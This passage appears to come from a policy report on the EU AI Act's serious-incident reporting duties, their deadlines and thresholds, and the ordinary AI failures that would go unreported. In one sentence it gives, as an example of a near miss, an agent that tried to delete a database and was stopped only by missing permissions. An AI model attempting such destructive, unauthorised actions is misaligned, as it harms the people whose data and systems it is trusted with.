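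Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, developers of high-risk systems have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if it disrupts critical infrastructure. The rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so this duty probably has little effect before then. A separate article requires reports of serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models.

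The Commission's draft guidance counts a large drop in accuracy or a temporary outage as a malfunction, but developers have to report it only if serious harm follows. Other EU laws require operators of essential services to report major disruptions whatever the cause, so regulators would learn of an outage that shut down part of a power grid. But they might not learn of one that left thousands of small firms unable to work for a day.

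Most of the ordinary failures in the earlier sections would also fall below these thresholds. A company wouldn't normally have to tell a regulator that its chatbot had given voters an outdated deadline, that a server fault had spoiled some answers for a month, or that a refund agent had underpaid one customer in a hundred. It wouldn't have to report an agent that tried to delete a database and failed only because it lacked permission, although knowing about such a near miss could help others prevent an accident.

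Companies could publish error rates from regular samples, along with how long each fault lasted and the share of requests it affected. Reporting every wrong answer would be impossible, since a large service may produce thousands a day. Anthropic published the share of affected requests for only one of its three faults in 2025, and it did so voluntarily.
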